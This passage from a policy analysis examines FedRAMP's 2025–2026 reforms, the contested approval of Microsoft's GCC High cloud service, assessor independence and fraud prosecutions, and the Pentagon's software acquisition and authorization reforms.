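Two recent changes reduce the risk that a vendor pays for authorization and then finds no buyers. FedRAMP (2026) says its new classes let vendors increase their spending as agencies' interest grows, so a start-up could begin with Class A and stop there if nobody buys. *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids* (Edwards, 2026) reports that vendors need not already hold an authorization to win a Veterans Affairs cloud contract, so a firm can win the contract before paying for approval. This second change also slightly weakens authorization as a lever for assurance, since companies that bid and lose will never have to go through the review.

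### How long approval takes

The official figures on time use different starting points, which makes the recent improvement look larger than it is.

According to FedRAMP's review of fiscal 2025, the final stage alone took more than a year, and sometimes nearly two, at the start of that year. A new vendor could expect the whole process to take two to three years, if it found a sponsor at all. In 2023, the Business Software Alliance had estimated 12 to 18 months for a new product and another four to 12 months for approval of a significant change to an existing one.

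By June 2025, FedRAMP was reporting 30 days or less "from submission to authorization". In July, FedRAMP (2025) said reviews typically took under five weeks, and in September it said final review took under 30 days. All three figures count from the day FedRAMP receives the finished package, so they leave out the time a vendor takes to prepare its service, hire an assessor, and find and satisfy a sponsor.

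The final stage of approval shrank from more than a year to about a month, which is a big improvement. But the faster final review would not have shortened the earlier work, which took roughly a year (the old total minus the old final stage), so approval as a whole did not shrink from three years to 30 days.

For AI companies, the wait to get changes approved may matter more than the wait for the first approval. A developer that updates its model every few months can't wait four to 12 months for permission each time. FedRAMP has been moving to a system in which vendors notify agencies of significant changes without asking for advance approval. This removes the delay, but agencies could be using a changed product before anyone outside the company has examined it.

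### Did FedRAMP get faster by reviewing less?

FedRAMP issued 144 authorizations in fiscal 2025, after averaging fewer than 50 a year over the previous five years. Much of this record total, which FedRAMP's *Timeline* calls historic, came from clearing a backlog. Nearly 90 services were waiting for final review when the year began. If FedRAMP approved almost all of them, they made up more than 60 per cent of the total. New applications rose much less. FedRAMP had received 69 packages by the end of July, compared with its previous full-year record of 67.

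The Marketplace has grown more slowly since. FedRAMP started fiscal 2025 with a little over 350 authorized services, so 144 more would make about 495. In late November 2026, fourteen months after that fiscal year ended, it listed 557. The net increase of about 62 looks closer to the old pace than to the record one, though FedRAMP may have approved many more services than that, since some leave the list.

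FedRAMP set the record by adding labour and making the final review less ambitious. By its own account, it moved nearly all its staff onto the queue, and the FedRAMP Board narrowed the review's purpose from "trying to eliminate all risk" to making sure that agencies had the information they needed to judge the risk themselves. Better evidence can't explain the record, because 131 of the 144 authorizations went through the old procedure.

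A narrower review might miss little if the sponsoring agency has already reviewed the service well. But in 2020, FedRAMP's reviewers were holding up services with unencrypted traffic that sponsors had been willing to accept. A reviewer who mainly checks that the sponsor has been told about the traffic would let those services through. FedRAMP's account of the year doesn't give the number of such problems that final reviewers used to catch or catch now.

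#### The record of 20x so far

The first 20x pilot produced 12 initial authorizations from 26 submissions, and the second produced eight from 14. These aren't pass rates, since FedRAMP said more approvals would follow in both cases. (Its September 2025 post gives 13 from 27 for the first pilot, which is the figure that makes the year's total come to 144.)

The companies in the pilots were also unusually well prepared. Two of the first four to win approval, InfusionPoints and Vanta, sell compliance services. The second pilot was open only to companies that had passed the first, AI services that FedRAMP had prioritised, and a few kinds of tool the programme needed. A company with no compliance specialists would probably have taken longer.

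Perplexity, an AI search company, received the first authorization under the full 20x rules at Class C, which is roughly the old Moderate level. FedRAMP announced it on November 2, 2026. The assessment firm Schellman (2026) reports that applications for this class opened on August 31, so the official process took at most nine weeks. This is the best evidence yet that 20x can be quick for a product that handles more than low-risk data, but it is only one case, and the nine weeks may not include months of preparation.

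The 20x programme has run late. In June 2025 FedRAMP expected to have a permanent process for Low-impact services within two months. In September it planned to open both the Low and Moderate routes to the public by March 2026, but they did not open until the end of August. A long government shutdown in autumn 2025 accounts for some of the delay.

20x is fast partly because many of its approvals are at lower levels. According to *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026), at the start of November the Marketplace had seven services in Class A, 12 with pilot approvals in Class B, 14 with pilot approvals in Class C, and one, Perplexity, with full Class C approval. More than half of the 20x approvals were at the two lowest levels. In April 2023, only about 7 per cent of agencies' authorizations were for Low-impact services. The first figure counts services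 and the second counts agencies' uses, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that 20x has so far dealt with easier cases.

Better evidence probably helps too. FedRAMP's assessment of the second pilot found that reviews went faster when vendors submitted files in a consistent, machine-readable format and briefly explained the purpose of each piece of evidence. Changes like these save time without removing a check. But 20x also eliminates the sponsor for Classes A to C, which removes both a slow stage and an independent reader. FedRAMP's figures don't separate the effect of better evidence from the effect of removing the sponsor.

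Agencies have not yet confirmed that FedRAMP has improved. In GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2026), published in June, 15 of 24 agencies reported difficulty obtaining authorized cloud services. GAO did much of that work before the 2025 reforms, so the finding describes the old system better than the new one. FedRAMP says agencies already use the pilot services widely, but it admits in the same blog post, which Will quotes, that it lacks the data to show this.

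### The cost reports that FedRAMP decided not to collect

Congress requires FedRAMP to regularly review the cost of independent assessments. In *RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs* (January 2026), FedRAMP admitted that it had "no insight into these costs", because vendors and assessors settle them in private contracts. It proposed that vendors report each assessment's price, hours of work, and start and end dates. Under the old procedure, vendors would also have estimated their costs for past years, and assessors would have signed a statement that the figures were accurate.

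FedRAMP would deny authorization to a new applicant that refused, and the applicant would have to wait three months to try again. If an existing vendor refused, FedRAMP would name it publicly and, after a three-month grace period, revoke its authorization for at least six months. FedRAMP promised not to share any figure that identified a company unless the law required it.

Thirty commenters responded, and FedRAMP dropped the plan on February 18, 2026. According to *Outcome from RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs* (FedRAMP, 2026), commenters saw the prices as private business information and the reporting as a burden unrelated to security. They also said that services differ too much for their costs to be compared, and some warned that companies might falsify their reports. FedRAMP agreed that the requirement was unreasonable. A week later, it also dropped a plan to publish basic prices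 for cloud services and assessors (FedRAMP, 2026).

These objections are weaker than FedRAMP's response suggests. A vendor knows what it paid its assessor, so reporting it for new assessments would have been a small burden. The differences between services are a reason to publish typical costs by class and size, which would help a start-up decide whether to apply. The risk of false reports is a stronger objection, since FedRAMP had no obvious way to audit the figures beyond the assessor's signature.

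The legal duty to review costs remains, and FedRAMP says it will have to rely on limited public information. That will make it hard for FedRAMP to show that 20x is cheaper, though it can say that 20x is faster.

The reports would also have helped to explain the speed. If assessments had taken fewer weeks but the same number of hours, the gain would have come from less waiting. If the hours had fallen too, FedRAMP would have known to ask whether automation had replaced manual work or assessors were testing less.

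## How independent is FedRAMP of the companies it reviews?

Vendors pay the assessors whose reports FedRAMP's staff read, though they don't pay the staff themselves. Vendors can also gain powerful allies in agencies that already use their products. In the best-documented dispute over a review, FedRAMP approved a Microsoft service that its own reviewers said they could not vouch for. The public knows about this mainly from a March 2026 investigation by ProPublica, a non-profit news organization. Its reporters read internal FedRAMP memos, emails and meeting minutes, and interviewed seven current and former government employees and contractors, some of whom spoke anonymously.

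### The approval of GCC High

Government Community Cloud High (GCC High) is a set of Microsoft's Office 365 services for sensitive government information. The US Justice Department wanted a service that only American citizens would maintain, and its specialists thought GCC High could meet this requirement. An assessor working for Microsoft evaluated it, and then the department did too. In early 2020 Melinda Rogers, the department's deputy chief information officer, approved it, and the department soon put it into general use.

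The application reached FedRAMP that April. Reviewers asked for diagrams showing how data moved through each service and where Microsoft encrypted it. Microsoft said this was too difficult, so the reviewers suggested starting with the email service, Exchange Online. Months later the company sent a paper on its encryption strategy but left out where along the route data was encrypted and decrypted. FedRAMP supplied a template, but the diagrams Microsoft returned never had enough detail. Members of the FedRAMP team told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely provided this information.

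John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact with the government, blamed FedRAMP for having no standard for the diagrams, so that "there was always something missing". His complaint has some merit, because FedRAMP was tightening its encryption demands in 2020 without changing the written rules. But the template specified the level of detail required. Two people who had worked on cloud services for federal customers also said that Microsoft's engineers had struggled for years to map its products, which are built on decades-old code. If so, Microsoft may have been unable rather than unwilling to draw the diagrams, which would be little more reassuring.

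In summer 2023 Chinese state hackers broke into GCC, a cheaper Microsoft service that FedRAMP had already authorized, and stole emails from the commerce secretary and other officials. The White House asked FedRAMP for a briefing, and FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, came away believing he had support for standing firm. In October he ended the review of GCC High. His staff had spent 480 hours on it and held 18 technical sessions with Microsoft. Microsoft could reapply but would have to start over.

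Two months later, the parties met at GSA's headquarters. Rogers, by then the Justice Department's chief information officer, sat beside Bergin and criticized FedRAMP's work, according to two people who were there. Bergin argued that FedRAMP should accept what the department and the assessor had already found. Pentagon officials were calling FedRAMP too, because defence contractors had bought GCC High and worried that using it broke the rules.

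Pete Waterman became FedRAMP's director in summer 2024 and restarted the review within about a month. A new team set the diagrams aside and looked at other evidence. It reviewed only two of the many services, Exchange Online and Teams, and found basic problems with scanning for vulnerabilities and fixing them on time. In its summary, the team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". It recommended approval anyway: "Not issuing an authorization would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H." FedRAMP authorized the product with conditions on December 26, 2024, and warned agencies of unknown risks in a cover report.

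#### What the companies and GSA say

Lorimer (2026), a Microsoft vice-president, replied to ProPublica's article in a blog post, *Built on Trust*, on the day it appeared. The post called recent reporting "flawed" and said that GCC High had passed a "comprehensive and exhaustive technical review". It also said that Microsoft supplied extensive documents and that a plan for dealing with remaining weaknesses is a normal part of an authorization. It didn't address the finding that the second team examined only two services. A Microsoft spokesperson told ProPublica that FedRAMP never sent the company the team's criticisms. Bergin called the criticisms "pretty damning" when reporters read them to him.

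Kratos, the assessment firm that recommended approval, stands by its work. It says Microsoft submitted every required diagram and denies that it would ever sign off on a product it could not fully vet. GSA did not answer questions about GCC High but repeated its view that FedRAMP's job is to inform agencies' own decisions about risk.

The approval is hard to defend even by that modest standard. The reviewers wrote that the gaps in Microsoft's documents "impair the ability to make informed risk decisions". Agencies could at least read about this in the cover report.

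FedRAMP approved GCC High without knowing how secure it was. That does not prove the product is insecure, and ProPublica reports no breach of it. The Justice Department also missed at least one important fact. In 2025 its officials learned from ProPublica's reporting that Microsoft used engineers in China to service its government cloud systems, including GCC High. ProPublica found that China-based staff had also maintained GCC for parts of the Treasury and Commerce departments. Microsoft admits that the security plan it gave the Justice Department did not mention foreign engineers, though it says it told officials about them before 2020. It has since stopped using China-based engineers on government systems. The department had chosen GCC High partly to satisfy its citizenship rule, but neither its own evaluation nor the assessor's seems to have established whether the product met that rule.

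### Why did FedRAMP approve it?

Capture means that a reviewing body comes to serve the interests of those it reviews. The GCC High approval served Microsoft's interests, but it could have happened for several reasons, which call for different remedies.

Microsoft paid the firms that assessed it, first Coalfire and then Kratos, but this can't explain the approval, because FedRAMP had known about the assessors' doubts since 2020. A former FedRAMP reviewer told ProPublica that both firms privately admitted they could not get the information they needed for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged confidential tips like these because it knew that assessors might not want to criticize a client in an official report. Kratos denies that its talks with FedRAMP were a back channel. If the reviewer is right, what the assessors wrote for Microsoft contradicted what they told FedRAMP. The favourable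 report mainly let Bergin argue that FedRAMP was refusing to believe an assessor it had accredited.

Later job moves have also raised suspicion. Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025. It also hired Lisa Monaco, who as deputy attorney general had launched a campaign against contractors that misstate their cybersecurity. Microsoft says that both hirings complied with ethics rules and that Rogers's had "absolutely no connection" with GCC High. Eric Mill, then a GSA official, said FedRAMP's staff thought Rogers was unwilling to pressure Microsoft.

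However, Rogers had reasons to want the approval whether or not she expected a job. She had introduced the product across her department, and she would have taken the blame if hackers had broken into a service that FedRAMP had refused. Her approval also came about five years before Microsoft hired her. ProPublica doesn't report that Monaco took any part in FedRAMP's decision, or that anyone at FedRAMP who made it later worked for Microsoft. The evidence for this explanation is therefore weak.

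The evidence that agencies had come to depend on GCC High is much stronger, because the reviewers gave that dependence as their reason. Agencies could use GCC High while FedRAMP was still reviewing it, and the FedRAMP Marketplace listed it as "in process", which advertised it to other buyers. By the end of 2024, the Justice and Energy departments and defence companies such as Boeing relied on it.

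Agencies' dependence on the product wasn't enough by itself to secure approval. They were already using it in October 2023, when Conrad ended the review. The situation changed afterwards, when the Justice Department pressed FedRAMP, the Pentagon asked about the delay, and a new director took over. Users had a reason to push for approval because they depended on the product, and Microsoft had time to find more users during the long review.

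A shortage of reviewers probably made matters worse. Reviewers spent 480 hours between April 2020 and October 2023, or fewer than three hours a week, on a product holding some of the government's most sensitive unclassified data. While the second team was at work, FedRAMP had a backlog of nearly 90 authorizations and planned only 50 for the year. More reviewers might have got beyond two services, but they would still have needed Microsoft's cooperation, and the team's leader complained about "getting stiff-armed" by the company.

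Of these explanations, Microsoft's payment of its assessors comes closest to capture. If the former reviewer's account is accurate, the assessment firms kept their doubts out of the official record to avoid upsetting a paying client. Agencies' dependence on the product did more to secure the approval, but this is better described as lock-in, because FedRAMP's reviewers recorded their own judgement and recommended approval to avoid disrupting agencies. An assessor with no financial tie to Microsoft would have faced the same missing diagrams, and FedRAMP would still have had to decide what to do about the agencies using the product.

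### Fewer people to check

FedRAMP is now much smaller than when it approved GCC High. In late 2024 it had about 80 contractors, according to sources in MeriTalk's *Program Shrinking to Core Feds, Monitoring Meetings Canceled*. By spring 2025 most of their contracts had expired and the number was falling toward zero, while FedRAMP had roughly 18 federal employees. In July it had 20 people in all. Nextgov's *GSA launches second phase of FedRAMP 20x backed by OMB* (2025) reports that staffing had risen to 28 by September, with a goal of 43 for the following year. FedRAMP's budget fell from $22 million to $11 million in fiscal 2025, and GSA allocated $10 million for 2026.

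ProPublica blames the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, for FedRAMP's smaller budget. FedRAMP says its budget shrank because it had spent the temporary money it received under the American Rescue Plan, a 2021 relief law.

These cuts came too late to explain the GCC High decision, but they make it harder to enforce the conditions attached to it. In early 2025 FedRAMP began cancelling its monthly monitoring meetings with approved vendors. Microsoft says it has met the conditions. Former FedRAMP workers told ProPublica that the programme has become little more than a rubber stamp. People who have left a shrinking office may judge it harshly, but the figures support some of their worry. GSA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Justification*, its budget request to Congress, counts 484 services that had been through FedRAMP by December 2025. Even if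 FedRAMP spent all of a $10 million budget on these services and reviewed no new ones, it would have about $21,000 a year for each.

At GAO's average of $1.55 million each, the 144 approvals of fiscal 2025 cost vendors about $223 million, some 20 times FedRAMP's budget for the year. The sponsoring agencies also spent money on reviews, but the government still spent little on checking evidence that was very expensive to produce.

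FedRAMP plans to hire 15 people on two-year terms for a "Cybersecurity Service", and it advertised the first four engineering posts in May 2026. In July, MeriTalk reported that officials had been told to at first consider only applicants with veterans' preference. Waterman wrote that FedRAMP's future was "pretty dark" if it could not recruit people who had worked on cloud services in the private sector. GSA's fiscal 2027 budget request includes a net increase of $3.2 million, and 11 more posts, for three divisions that include FedRAMP.

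Short terms would keep the staff's knowledge current, but they would also encourage the kind of job moves that raised suspicion over GCC High. An engineer who expects to return to the cloud industry in two years has a reason to avoid antagonizing companies in it. A ban on reviewing recent or likely employers would reduce the risk but make recruiting even harder.

FedRAMP has some protection against lobbying. According to FedRAMP's *Getting Support*, its staff must follow ethics and financial disclosure rules, and they may meet individual companies only in strictly limited cases, under procedures vetted by GSA's lawyers. This should stop a vendor from arranging a private meeting to argue its case, but it doesn't stop a large agency from arguing on the vendor's behalf.

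### Punishing bad assessments and false claims

FedRAMP can put an assessor on a corrective action plan, and an assessor that doesn't improve can eventually lose its accreditation. FedRAMP put Kratos on one because it believed the firm should have challenged Microsoft more. Kratos disagreed, but gave some of its assessors extra training.

Losing accreditation would be a severe penalty for an assessor, but the risk is remote. A dissatisfied client can easily hire another firm. Microsoft replaced Coalfire with Kratos, although ProPublica doesn't say why. FedRAMP also refuses to mediate between vendors and assessors, so an assessor whose client withholds documents has little support. GSA says the assessor should record the problem as a formal finding, which is good advice, but a firm that does so may lose the client.

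The government can also prosecute people who lie to assessors. In December 2025 a federal grand jury indicted Danielle Hillmer, a former manager at a contractor that ProPublica names as Accenture. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Senior Manager for Government Contractor Charged in Cybersecurity Fraud Scheme* (2025) alleges that she claimed security controls were in place when they weren't, and told others to hide the system's true state during tests and demonstrations. She faces two counts of wire fraud, one of major government fraud and two of obstructing a federal audit. The wire fraud charges carry up to 20 years in prison. She has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have not charged Accenture, which says it reported the matter to the government.

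Prosecutors say Kratos found that the company had not met more than 100 security controls and other requirements, according to *United States of America v. Danielle Hillmer*, an order of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. They allege that Hillmer received this warning and still told the government the controls were in place. Kratos seems to have been willing to give the company bad news in private, just as it reportedly gave FedRAMP bad news about Microsoft in private. In both cases, the difficulty was getting the bad news into the documents officials rely on.

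The case is moving slowly. The alleged fraud ended in November 2021, four years before the indictment. On June 17, 2026, the judge rejected Hillmer's request for a more detailed account of the charges, noting that the government had already handed over more than 17 million pages of evidence.

Before this, the Justice Department had mostly used the False Claims Act, a civil law that lets the government recover money from contractors who bill it dishonestly. Hogan Lovells' *DOJ brings individual criminal charges for FedRAMP fraud* reports that the department reached several cybersecurity settlements with companies in 2025. Criminal charges also put individual managers at risk of prison, which may deter them more than a settlement deters a company.

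### What would the remedies cost?

The government could pay assessors itself, which would remove their reason to please the vendor. At the $367,000 that one vendor in GAO's sample paid its assessor, assessing as many services as were approved in fiscal 2025 would cost about $53 million, nearly five times FedRAMP's budget, and yearly reassessments would add more. FedRAMP could instead assign assessors at random while vendors continue to pay. Vendors could no longer shop around, so FedRAMP would have to set or cap the fees, and it has chosen not to collect the price data it would need. Random assignment would still be worth trying for the most sensitive services, because it costs the government little and an assessor that can't lose its next job by being strict has less reason to keep its doubts private.

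Prosecuting more people would require investigators, lawyers and time. The threat of prosecution probably deters outright lies, but it does much less to stop vendors from leaving information out. ProPublica found no public sign of a fraud case over GCC High, and the reviewers' main complaint was that Microsoft had not given them enough detail. The threat may also lead vendors to make vaguer claims. The Security Decision Records that 20x requires should help, since a specific false answer is easier to prosecute than an incomplete diagram. A case over GCC High would also be difficult because the Justice Department, which would bring the prosecution, was the product's sponsor.

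FedRAMP already has the power to refuse a product, and Conrad used it. To make a refusal last, FedRAMP could publish a standard for the documents it needs and let an application lapse if the vendor doesn't supply them within, say, six months. Writing the standard would be cheap, and it would answer Microsoft's complaint. FedRAMP would also need more reviewers. If the $3.2 million that GSA wants for 11 posts is a guide, 15 more people would cost about $4.4 million a year. (Some of GSA's money is for contractors, so this is probably too high.)

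If FedRAMP refuses a product, the greater burden falls on agencies that already use it and would have to move their data and retrain their staff. Refusal may also hurt other vendors, because many approved products run on other approved products.

A ban on using products before FedRAMP approves them would keep this cost from building up. It would have prevented most of the trouble with GCC High, but the Justice Department would have waited almost five years for its new system. The department considered the cloud an improvement on its old data centres, so waiting might have left it less secure. Now that final reviews take about a month, a ban would usually cause a much shorter delay. GAO has confirmed that OMB now has a process for holding agencies accountable for authorizing services through FedRAMP, but that process wouldn't have stopped the Justice Department, which was following the rules.

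A milder rule would let the sponsor use the product but bar everyone else until FedRAMP decides. Under that rule, FedRAMP might have had to consider objections from only one department in 2024, instead of from several agencies and much of the defence industry. This looks like the best trade-off among these remedies, because it addresses the main cause of the approval and still lets one agency try the product.

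FedRAMP's redesign already reduces the risk of lock-in, because a vendor that needs no sponsor can get its review before any agency has adopted the product. But Class D, the equivalent of the old level at which FedRAMP approved GCC High, still requires a sponsor. Agencies can therefore still become locked into a product for their most sensitive data before FedRAMP reviews it.

Popular AI services may be hard to refuse even without a sponsor. The government's chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, told vendors in September 2025 that products in high demand would get special attention if they met the criteria, according to Nextgov. He cited conversational AI as an example of what agencies want most. Reviewing these products first makes sense if the review comes before agencies build their work around them. Otherwise, FedRAMP will face the same choice it faced with Microsoft.

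## What have the Pentagon's software acquisition reforms achieved?

Since 2019 the Pentagon has tried to buy software faster and approve it with less paperwork. It spends far more than any civilian agency, and the defense secretary can order its buyers to change how they work. Its record is therefore a good test of how much a powerful buyer can change by issuing rules, apart from any effect those rules have on the rest of the market.

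### A purchasing system built for hardware

Under the traditional "waterfall" method of buying military software, officials first list everything the system must do, contractors then spend years building it, and testers and security reviewers examine the result near the end. According to GAO's *Defense Software Acquisitions* (2023), delivering software this way could take more than ten years. The usual alternative, Agile, aims to give users working software in less than a year and then improve it in small steps.

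Lord and Patt use the F-35 fighter as their example of the old method in *Compiling Advantage*. Planning, testing and delivering a new block of the aircraft's core software can take years. They trace this to an early decision to seek performance from a highly integrated system. In such a system, changing one part can mean retesting many others.

The budget adds to the problem. The department has to secure long-term money for a weapon before it knows what the military needs, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026).

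Congress commissioned a study from the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers then chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. In the resulting report, *Software Is Never Done*, McQuade, Murray and colleagues (2019) urged the Pentagon to stop treating software as a product that is ever finished. The report's main themes were that speed is the most important measure, that skilled people matter, and that software differs from hardware and comes in different types (MeriTalk, *Defense Innovation Board Calls for Overhaul in DoD Software Acquisition*). Of its ten main recommendations (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *DIB Calls for Revamped View of Software Development, Acquisition*, 2019), five bear most directly on review and approval.

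| Recommendation | What happened |
|---|---|
| Create a purchasing route designed for software | Congress required one in 2019, and the department issued the rules in October 2020 |
| Pay for developing, buying and maintaining software from one budget line | Congress allowed a pilot for a handful of programmes from fiscal 2021 |
| Replace rigid requirements with lists of desired features | The department did this for programmes on the new route |
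| Let one military service rely on another's security approval | The department has ordered this more than once |
| Train buyers in modern software methods | The department wrote a plan in 2020 and reported to Congress on its progress in 2021 |

### How the Software Acquisition Pathway works

The new route is the Software Acquisition Pathway, one of six ways the department can now buy things. A programme on it goes through roughly these steps:

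1. A senior official signs a memorandum that lets the programme start planning. The programme also needs a draft "capability needs statement", a high-level description of what users need. This takes the place of a much more detailed requirements document.
2. The programme and the users' organization sign an agreement on how users will take part in development.
3. Developers build a minimum viable product, an early version for users to try. They then build a minimum viable capability release, the first version good enough for real operations.
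4. Within a year of first committing development money, the programme must show that the software is effective enough for operational use.
5. The programme keeps releasing improvements, and users periodically judge whether the results are worth the money.

Government and contractor teams must also use modern methods such as DevSecOps, in which developers, security specialists and the people who run the software work together on frequent releases, according to DefenseScoop (2025).

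The important change for assurance is that overseers, who used to approve a long description of a future system, are now supposed to judge working software every year. FedRAMP 20x similarly moves from written security plans to recurring evidence.

Programmes don't always make this change. In *Transforming Acquisition for Speed, Agility, and Effectiveness*, O'Hearn and Smith (2026) list common mistakes. Both work at the Software Engineering Institute, a Carnegie Mellon University research centre that helped design the pathway and advises programmes on it. Some teams copy their old requirements document into the new template. Others write a needs statement so thin that it omits reliability, which designers need to know about early. Some user agreements involve people too far from the daily work to give useful feedback. Teams also learn of delays and overspending too late to fix them, even though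 early warning is one of the main benefits claimed for the method.

O'Hearn and Smith think the pathway can accommodate AI, but they warn that a model's results get worse as the data it receives drifts from the data it was trained on, so someone has to monitor the model and perhaps retrain it. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* raises a similar concern about changing data and models. A yearly demonstration could easily miss a decline that starts a month later.

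### Have users received working software sooner?

The pathway grew steadily while it was voluntary. It had 50 programmes in April 2023, 57 that August, and 82 by March 2025, according to DevX, a technology website. But few big weapons programmes use it. GAO sent questionnaires to 72 of the most expensive programmes for its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July. Three reported using the pathway, up from none the year before.

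Even those three programs provide little evidence about whether the pathway is faster. Two of them, a satellite ground system called FORGE and a new generation of military GPS receivers, moved to it only after reaching the five-year limit on a different fast route. The Army uses the pathway for extra capabilities on the third, its XM30 combat vehicle, while contractors develop the vehicle's built-in software under other rules.

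GAO's sample also leaves out programmes that use only the pathway, which would provide most of the useful evidence. Finding out whether users benefit would require comparing how long pathway programmes take to deliver a first usable release with how long similar programmes outside the pathway take. The one-year deadline can't replace that comparison because it is a requirement, not a measured result.

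Evidence that working methods have changed is stronger outside the pathway. GAO found 51 large weapon programmes using a modern approach such as Agile, down from 55 a year earlier, but a larger share of programmes now included practices linked to success, such as user feedback. The Defense Science Board, another advisory panel, had recommended software factories in 2018, but fewer than half of the programmes had one of these shared sets of tools for building and testing code.

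All 11 of the department's major business IT programmes that were building software in 2025 used iterative methods, according to GAO. But three did not use the required measures of progress and customer satisfaction, so their managers would struggle to show that users were better off.

Programmes that report using Agile can still deliver software slowly. In an earlier interview with Federal News Network, GAO's Shelby Oakley described an Army air and missile defence programme that reported using Agile but delivered software every 10 to 12 months, rather than at the recommended interval of a couple of weeks.

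The reforms have produced some gains. *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* (Schmidt and Guertin, 2026) gives two examples. In 2024 the Navy updated the Aegis combat software on a warship at sea. Under Replicator, a project to buy large numbers of drones, the Pentagon awarded contracts for prototypes in as little as 110 days, compared with 12 to 18 months under older procedures. However, the Aegis example covers only one ship, and awarding contracts faster doesn't guarantee working drones. The reforms seem to have made modern methods normal among the department's developers, but the evidence that users now get better software sooner is mostly individual examples.

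### The orders of 2025

On March 6, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the pathway the preferred way to develop software for both weapons and business systems. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Directing Modern Software Acquisition to Maximize Lethality* (2025), also pushed buyers towards contracts that avoid many of the normal purchasing rules and appeal to companies new to defence work. Few programmes had volunteered to use the pathway before then, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Meeting the Software Challenge*.

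The three weapon programmes that GAO found are a small result for such a broad order. But some of the data dates from January 2026, only ten months after the memorandum, and a programme with signed contracts can't easily change its rules. It would be fairer to judge the order by programmes that started after it.

In November 2025 the department went further with its *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*. The department plans to manage related weapons as portfolios instead of one at a time, fit test plans to each programme's size and type, and give weapons modular designs so that parts are easier to replace. Congress wrote related changes into the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026.

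The reforms have produced few results so far. In July 2026 GAO reported that the average time for a major weapon programme to deliver its first capability had risen to more than 12 years. The reforms have had little time to affect that average, which mostly reflects hardware and decisions made long before the strategy, so it doesn't show that they failed.

The rules for programmes outside the pathway have also lagged. In 2023 GAO recommended that the department build Agile principles into its requirements and oversight policies for every programme that uses Agile. The recommendations were still open in 2026, though a department representative told GAO that new policies would enter formal coordination by the last quarter of that fiscal year. Until the policies change, 48 of the 51 programmes using modern methods are working under rules generally designed for older methods.

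The department's other fast route, the middle tier of acquisition, shows that a faster procedure can shorten waits but can't make an unready technology work. The route is meant for prototypes and products that can be ready within five years. According to GAO, 18 of 40 programmes entered it with immature technologies between 2018 and 2025. Nine programmes that began with several immature technologies made only limited progress on them.

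### Getting permission to run the software

A programme cannot use finished software until an official signs an authority to operate. Since 2014 the department has made that decision through its Risk Management Framework, which draws on the same NIST catalogue of controls as FedRAMP. The law firm PilieroMazza, in *SWIFT to Launch May 1*, says the pathway helped programmes move faster but this approval remained a bottleneck. It cites a January 2025 report in which the Defense Innovation Board blamed manual reviews and extensive documentation.

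The department's first response was the continuous authorization to operate (ATO). Normally an official approves a particular version of a system and reviews it again after major changes. With a continuous ATO, the official approves how a team builds, checks and monitors its software, and the team can release updates without seeking approval each time. In a February 2022 memorandum, the department set three conditions: constant monitoring of security controls, active defence against attacks, and a secure process for building software from trusted components.

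This approach would suit frequently updated AI products, but if the automated checks miss a flaw, every release can pass with it. An outsider therefore has to test the checks as well as the product.

In April 2025 Katie Arrington, then performing the duties of chief information officer, created the Software Fast Track, or SWFT, to change how the department tests and authorizes software, according to the DoD CIO's *Software Fast Track Initiative* (2025). She described a scheme in which vendors would submit an inventory of their software's components, backed by a third party, and automated tools would help officials assess the risk. (A separate scheme, CMMC, certifies the security of a supplier's own network.)

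Industry submitted more than 500 detailed responses, and officials planned to draft a framework by the end of July 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans to Release Final SWFT Framework in July*. By December, SWFT was turning from a "90-day sprint" into a permanent scheme, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon SWFT Responses Back Shift to Continuous Software Authorization*.

In September 2025, the department announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, a replacement for the Risk Management Framework. It divides a system's life into design, building, testing, connection to the network, and operation. It relies on automation and continuous monitoring, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct*.

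This is still mostly plans and announcements. Better evidence would be how long finished products waited for signed approval before and after SWFT, and how many serious flaws turned up later.

#### Does one service accept another's approval?

The department has for years told its services to reuse one another's tests and approvals, a practice it calls reciprocity. McQuade and colleagues recommended it in 2019. In May 2024, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks ordered officials to practice reciprocity unless the security risk was too great. It is also one of the ten principles of the 2025 framework.

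An organization that was following such an order would have less need to repeat it. This is only indirect evidence, since leaders may repeat an order to extend it or stress its importance. The department seems not to publish a count of reused approvals, as FedRAMP used to. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether the Army routinely accepts the Air Force's approvals or repeats most of the work.

SWFT may help by centralizing approval. The software security company Anchore says any defence agency will be able to use authorized software immediately. However, Anchore sells tools for meeting such requirements, and it is describing the scheme's design, not its results. FedRAMP was also supposed to let agencies reuse a central review, but many kept repeating the review themselves.

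### The cuts to independent testing

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983. This followed failures that included the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun and deadly malfunctions of the M16 rifle, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), an advocacy group. The military services run most operational tests, in which ordinary troops use a weapon under realistic conditions. The director's office, whose staff don't work for the service that wants the weapon, reviews the plans and results and reports to Congress.

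On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink and to drop any functions that were redundant or not required by law. He expected this to save $300 million a year and get weapons to troops faster, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The office had 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, and was left with 30. Even at $300,000 a post, cutting 96 posts would save less than $29 million a year, so most of the expected saving must come from elsewhere, probably contractors.

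GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) breaks down the authorized civilian posts by area. The figures from before the cut add up to only 89, so the breakdown apparently omits some of the 126 posts.

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
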